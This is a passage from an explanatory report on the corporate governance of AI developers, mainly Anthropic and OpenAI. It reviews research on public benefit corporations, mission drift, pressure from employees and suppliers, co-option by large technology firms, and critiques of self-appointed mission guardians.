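In the newer study, 11.2% of PBCs raised venture money within three years of founding, compared with 5.6% of other start-ups. The gap shrank to 2.9 percentage points when Chen and Mezzanotti excluded companies that became PBCs later and controlled for founding year. That gap is still large, but founders who choose the PBC form may differ in other ways that attract investors.

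The timing of conversions helps answer this objection. Among companies that converted to a PBC and raised venture money, nearly 80% converted in the same quarter as their first venture investment or later. Venture investors can usually veto such a change, so most of the investors in these companies must have accepted it.

Chen and Mezzanotti think the main reason is that some investors want social benefits as well as profit. A venture firm became 13 percentage points more likely to back a PBC in a given year after it raised a fund with social aims. When American states told public pension funds to consider only financial returns, the share of venture deals that went to PBCs in those states fell by 0.9 percentage points, from an average of 1.2%. Support for PBCs may therefore fade when political or financial fashions change.

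Neither study compares the vetoes or other special terms that investors obtained. In OpenAI's 2024 and 2025 funding rounds, for example, investors accepted the company's unusual structure only on condition that the company change it. Researchers who looked only at the size of those rounds would count them as successes for the structure.

Anthropic's fundraising is also far outside the range of the early evidence. Its Series E alone raised more than all 295 companies together had raised in seven years. Its listing fits another of Chen and Mezzanotti's findings, that no venture-backed PBC had given up that status before or around its public offering.

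Giving up PBC status has become easier. Delaware once required two-thirds of the shares to approve the change, but since 2020 a simple majority has been enough. The law professors Fisch and Davidoff Solomon therefore question how much PBC status protects a listed company's purpose. At Anthropic, public shareholders can't form that majority without the founders, and the board would also have to propose the change. This voting structure makes PBC status safer there than at most listed PBCs.

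### Why shareholders might sell out a mission they support

The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales argued that managers should pursue what shareholders want overall, even if that lowers profits. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, sets out their reasoning. Shareholders care about more than money, and governments can't regulate away every harm. Shareholders also can't always make up for harm by donating their profits, because some harms are much cheaper to prevent than to repair.

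Hart and Zingales also explained why a listed company might fail to do this. Suppose its shares are worth $100 and a bidder who plans to remove costly safeguards offers $105. A small shareholder would give up $10 a share to keep the safeguards if the decision were theirs alone. But they think their shares have only a 1% chance of deciding the outcome, so they weigh 10 cents against a $5 gain and sell. If everyone reasons this way, the bidder wins even though most shareholders would have voted to keep the safeguards. Managers who foresee this may remove the safeguards themselves to avoid a takeover. Hart and Zingales call this process "amoral drift".

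The research suggests several defences against mission drift, including promises in the charter, shares with unequal votes, and a board like a charitable foundation's. Anthropic has a version of each. A hostile bidder could not win control of the company, so the risk of drift through a hostile takeover hardly applies.

A bigger problem for AI is that the argument treats shareholders' wishes as a good guide to what a company should do, when an AI catastrophe would also harm billions of people who own no shares. Even shareholders who care about safety disagree about whether Anthropic should slow down or stay ahead of less careful rivals. The defences also take power from the shareholders whose wishes the company is supposed to follow, so somebody else has to work out what those wishes are.

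### Pressure from employees and suppliers

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* argues that the founders of OpenAI and Anthropic guarded against shareholders with votes when they should have worried more about employees and suppliers, to whom they gave large financial stakes. The chapter calls these groups "superstakeholders". An AI company can't easily replace its leading researchers or its source of computing, so if both groups profit from growth, they can push the company towards it without controlling the board.

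OpenAI's 2023 crisis fits this account closely, because the company's staff threatened to leave and its main supplier offered to hire them. According to the chapter, Anthropic will probably drift too.

That prediction assumes that people with valuable shares will put profit first when it conflicts with the mission. But many of Anthropic's employees joined because of its stated purpose, and now that the company is listed, those who sell some shares can better afford to resign over a safety dispute. Its suppliers compete with each other for business, so they don't act as one group. In 2026, Anthropic kept both of its restrictions even though some investors wanted it to settle with the Pentagon. However, one refusal during a period of very fast growth is limited evidence. A better test would be a safety decision that cost employees and suppliers a lot of money at the same time.

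The chapter also finds a weakness in the means of holding Anthropic's trustees to their purpose. Anthropic's legal advisers said in 2023 that the company and some groups of long-term stockholders could sue the trustees. Stockholders might sue over caution that cost them money, but they would have little reason to sue trustees who allowed something unsafe and profitable.

European companies owned by foundations are a more hopeful comparison. The chapter cites research by Henry Hansmann and Steen Thomsen that found these companies relatively successful, and most successful when the foundation's directors are separate from the company's managers and think of themselves as its owners. OpenAI has little of this separation, because its foundation and its company have almost the same directors. Anthropic's trustees are more separate, but most of the original ones have left, and trustees who serve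 so briefly may not feel much like owners.

### Could large technology companies co-opt their challengers?

In *Coopting Disruption*, the law professors Mark Lemley and Matthew Wansley argue that the largest technology companies have learned to prevent newer ones from displacing them. The large companies look for promising start-ups, invest in them, and decide which ones get the resources they need to grow. They also support regulation that makes competition harder and buy companies that become a threat.

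The argument assumes that the large companies control something the challenger can't get elsewhere, that they have more to lose in their existing markets than to gain from the new one, and that competition authorities will let them act. Very few companies can supply computing on the scale Anthropic needs, and the authorities have so far not intervened against Amazon's and Google's stakes in the company.

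The other conditions fit Anthropic less well. It is too expensive for almost anyone to buy, and its founders could refuse a bid. Google has a search business to protect from AI, but Amazon has much less to lose in search and earns money whenever its customers use Claude. If Google tried to hold Anthropic back, Amazon and Microsoft would welcome the extra business.

Co-option would also affect safety differently from the pressures described above. A large company protecting its old business might slow a challenger down, which could leave more time for safety work. But the challenger would lose its independence, and the large company could just as easily use the challenger's technology to speed up its own AI work.

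### When the guardians are the problem

Most of these theories assume that a mission needs protection from people who want profit. Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School worry instead about the people who protect the mission. In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (2026), whose abstract LexBlog published, they argue that OpenAI and Anthropic let "self-appointed mission guardians" decide how much of the investors' profit to give up. They have found only one earlier case of this arrangement, the independent board of Ben & Jerry's, and conclude that it hurt investors and achieved the opposite of its mission.

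Press coverage of the paper raised two nearly opposite concerns. Governance Intelligence's *OpenAI, Anthropic and the governance risks of ‘self-appointed mission guardians’* (2026) stressed that investors provide the money but don't have the final say. The headline of QOSHE's *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (2026) warned that investors could overrule the mission. Anthropic's later charter made such a veto much less likely, but it did nothing to reassure investors worried about lacking the final say.

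Ben & Jerry's is only one company, which makes it a weak basis for predictions about AI developers. Its board was also unusual because it oversaw one brand inside a much larger company whose managers disagreed with it. OpenAI's nonprofit board is a closer comparison, and its failed attempt to remove Altman in 2023 gives Fried and Reiter some support. The directors who joined afterwards came mostly from government and the technology industry rather than from AI safety. Anthropic's trustees have not publicly fought its executives over anything comparable, so nobody yet knows whether they would do better.
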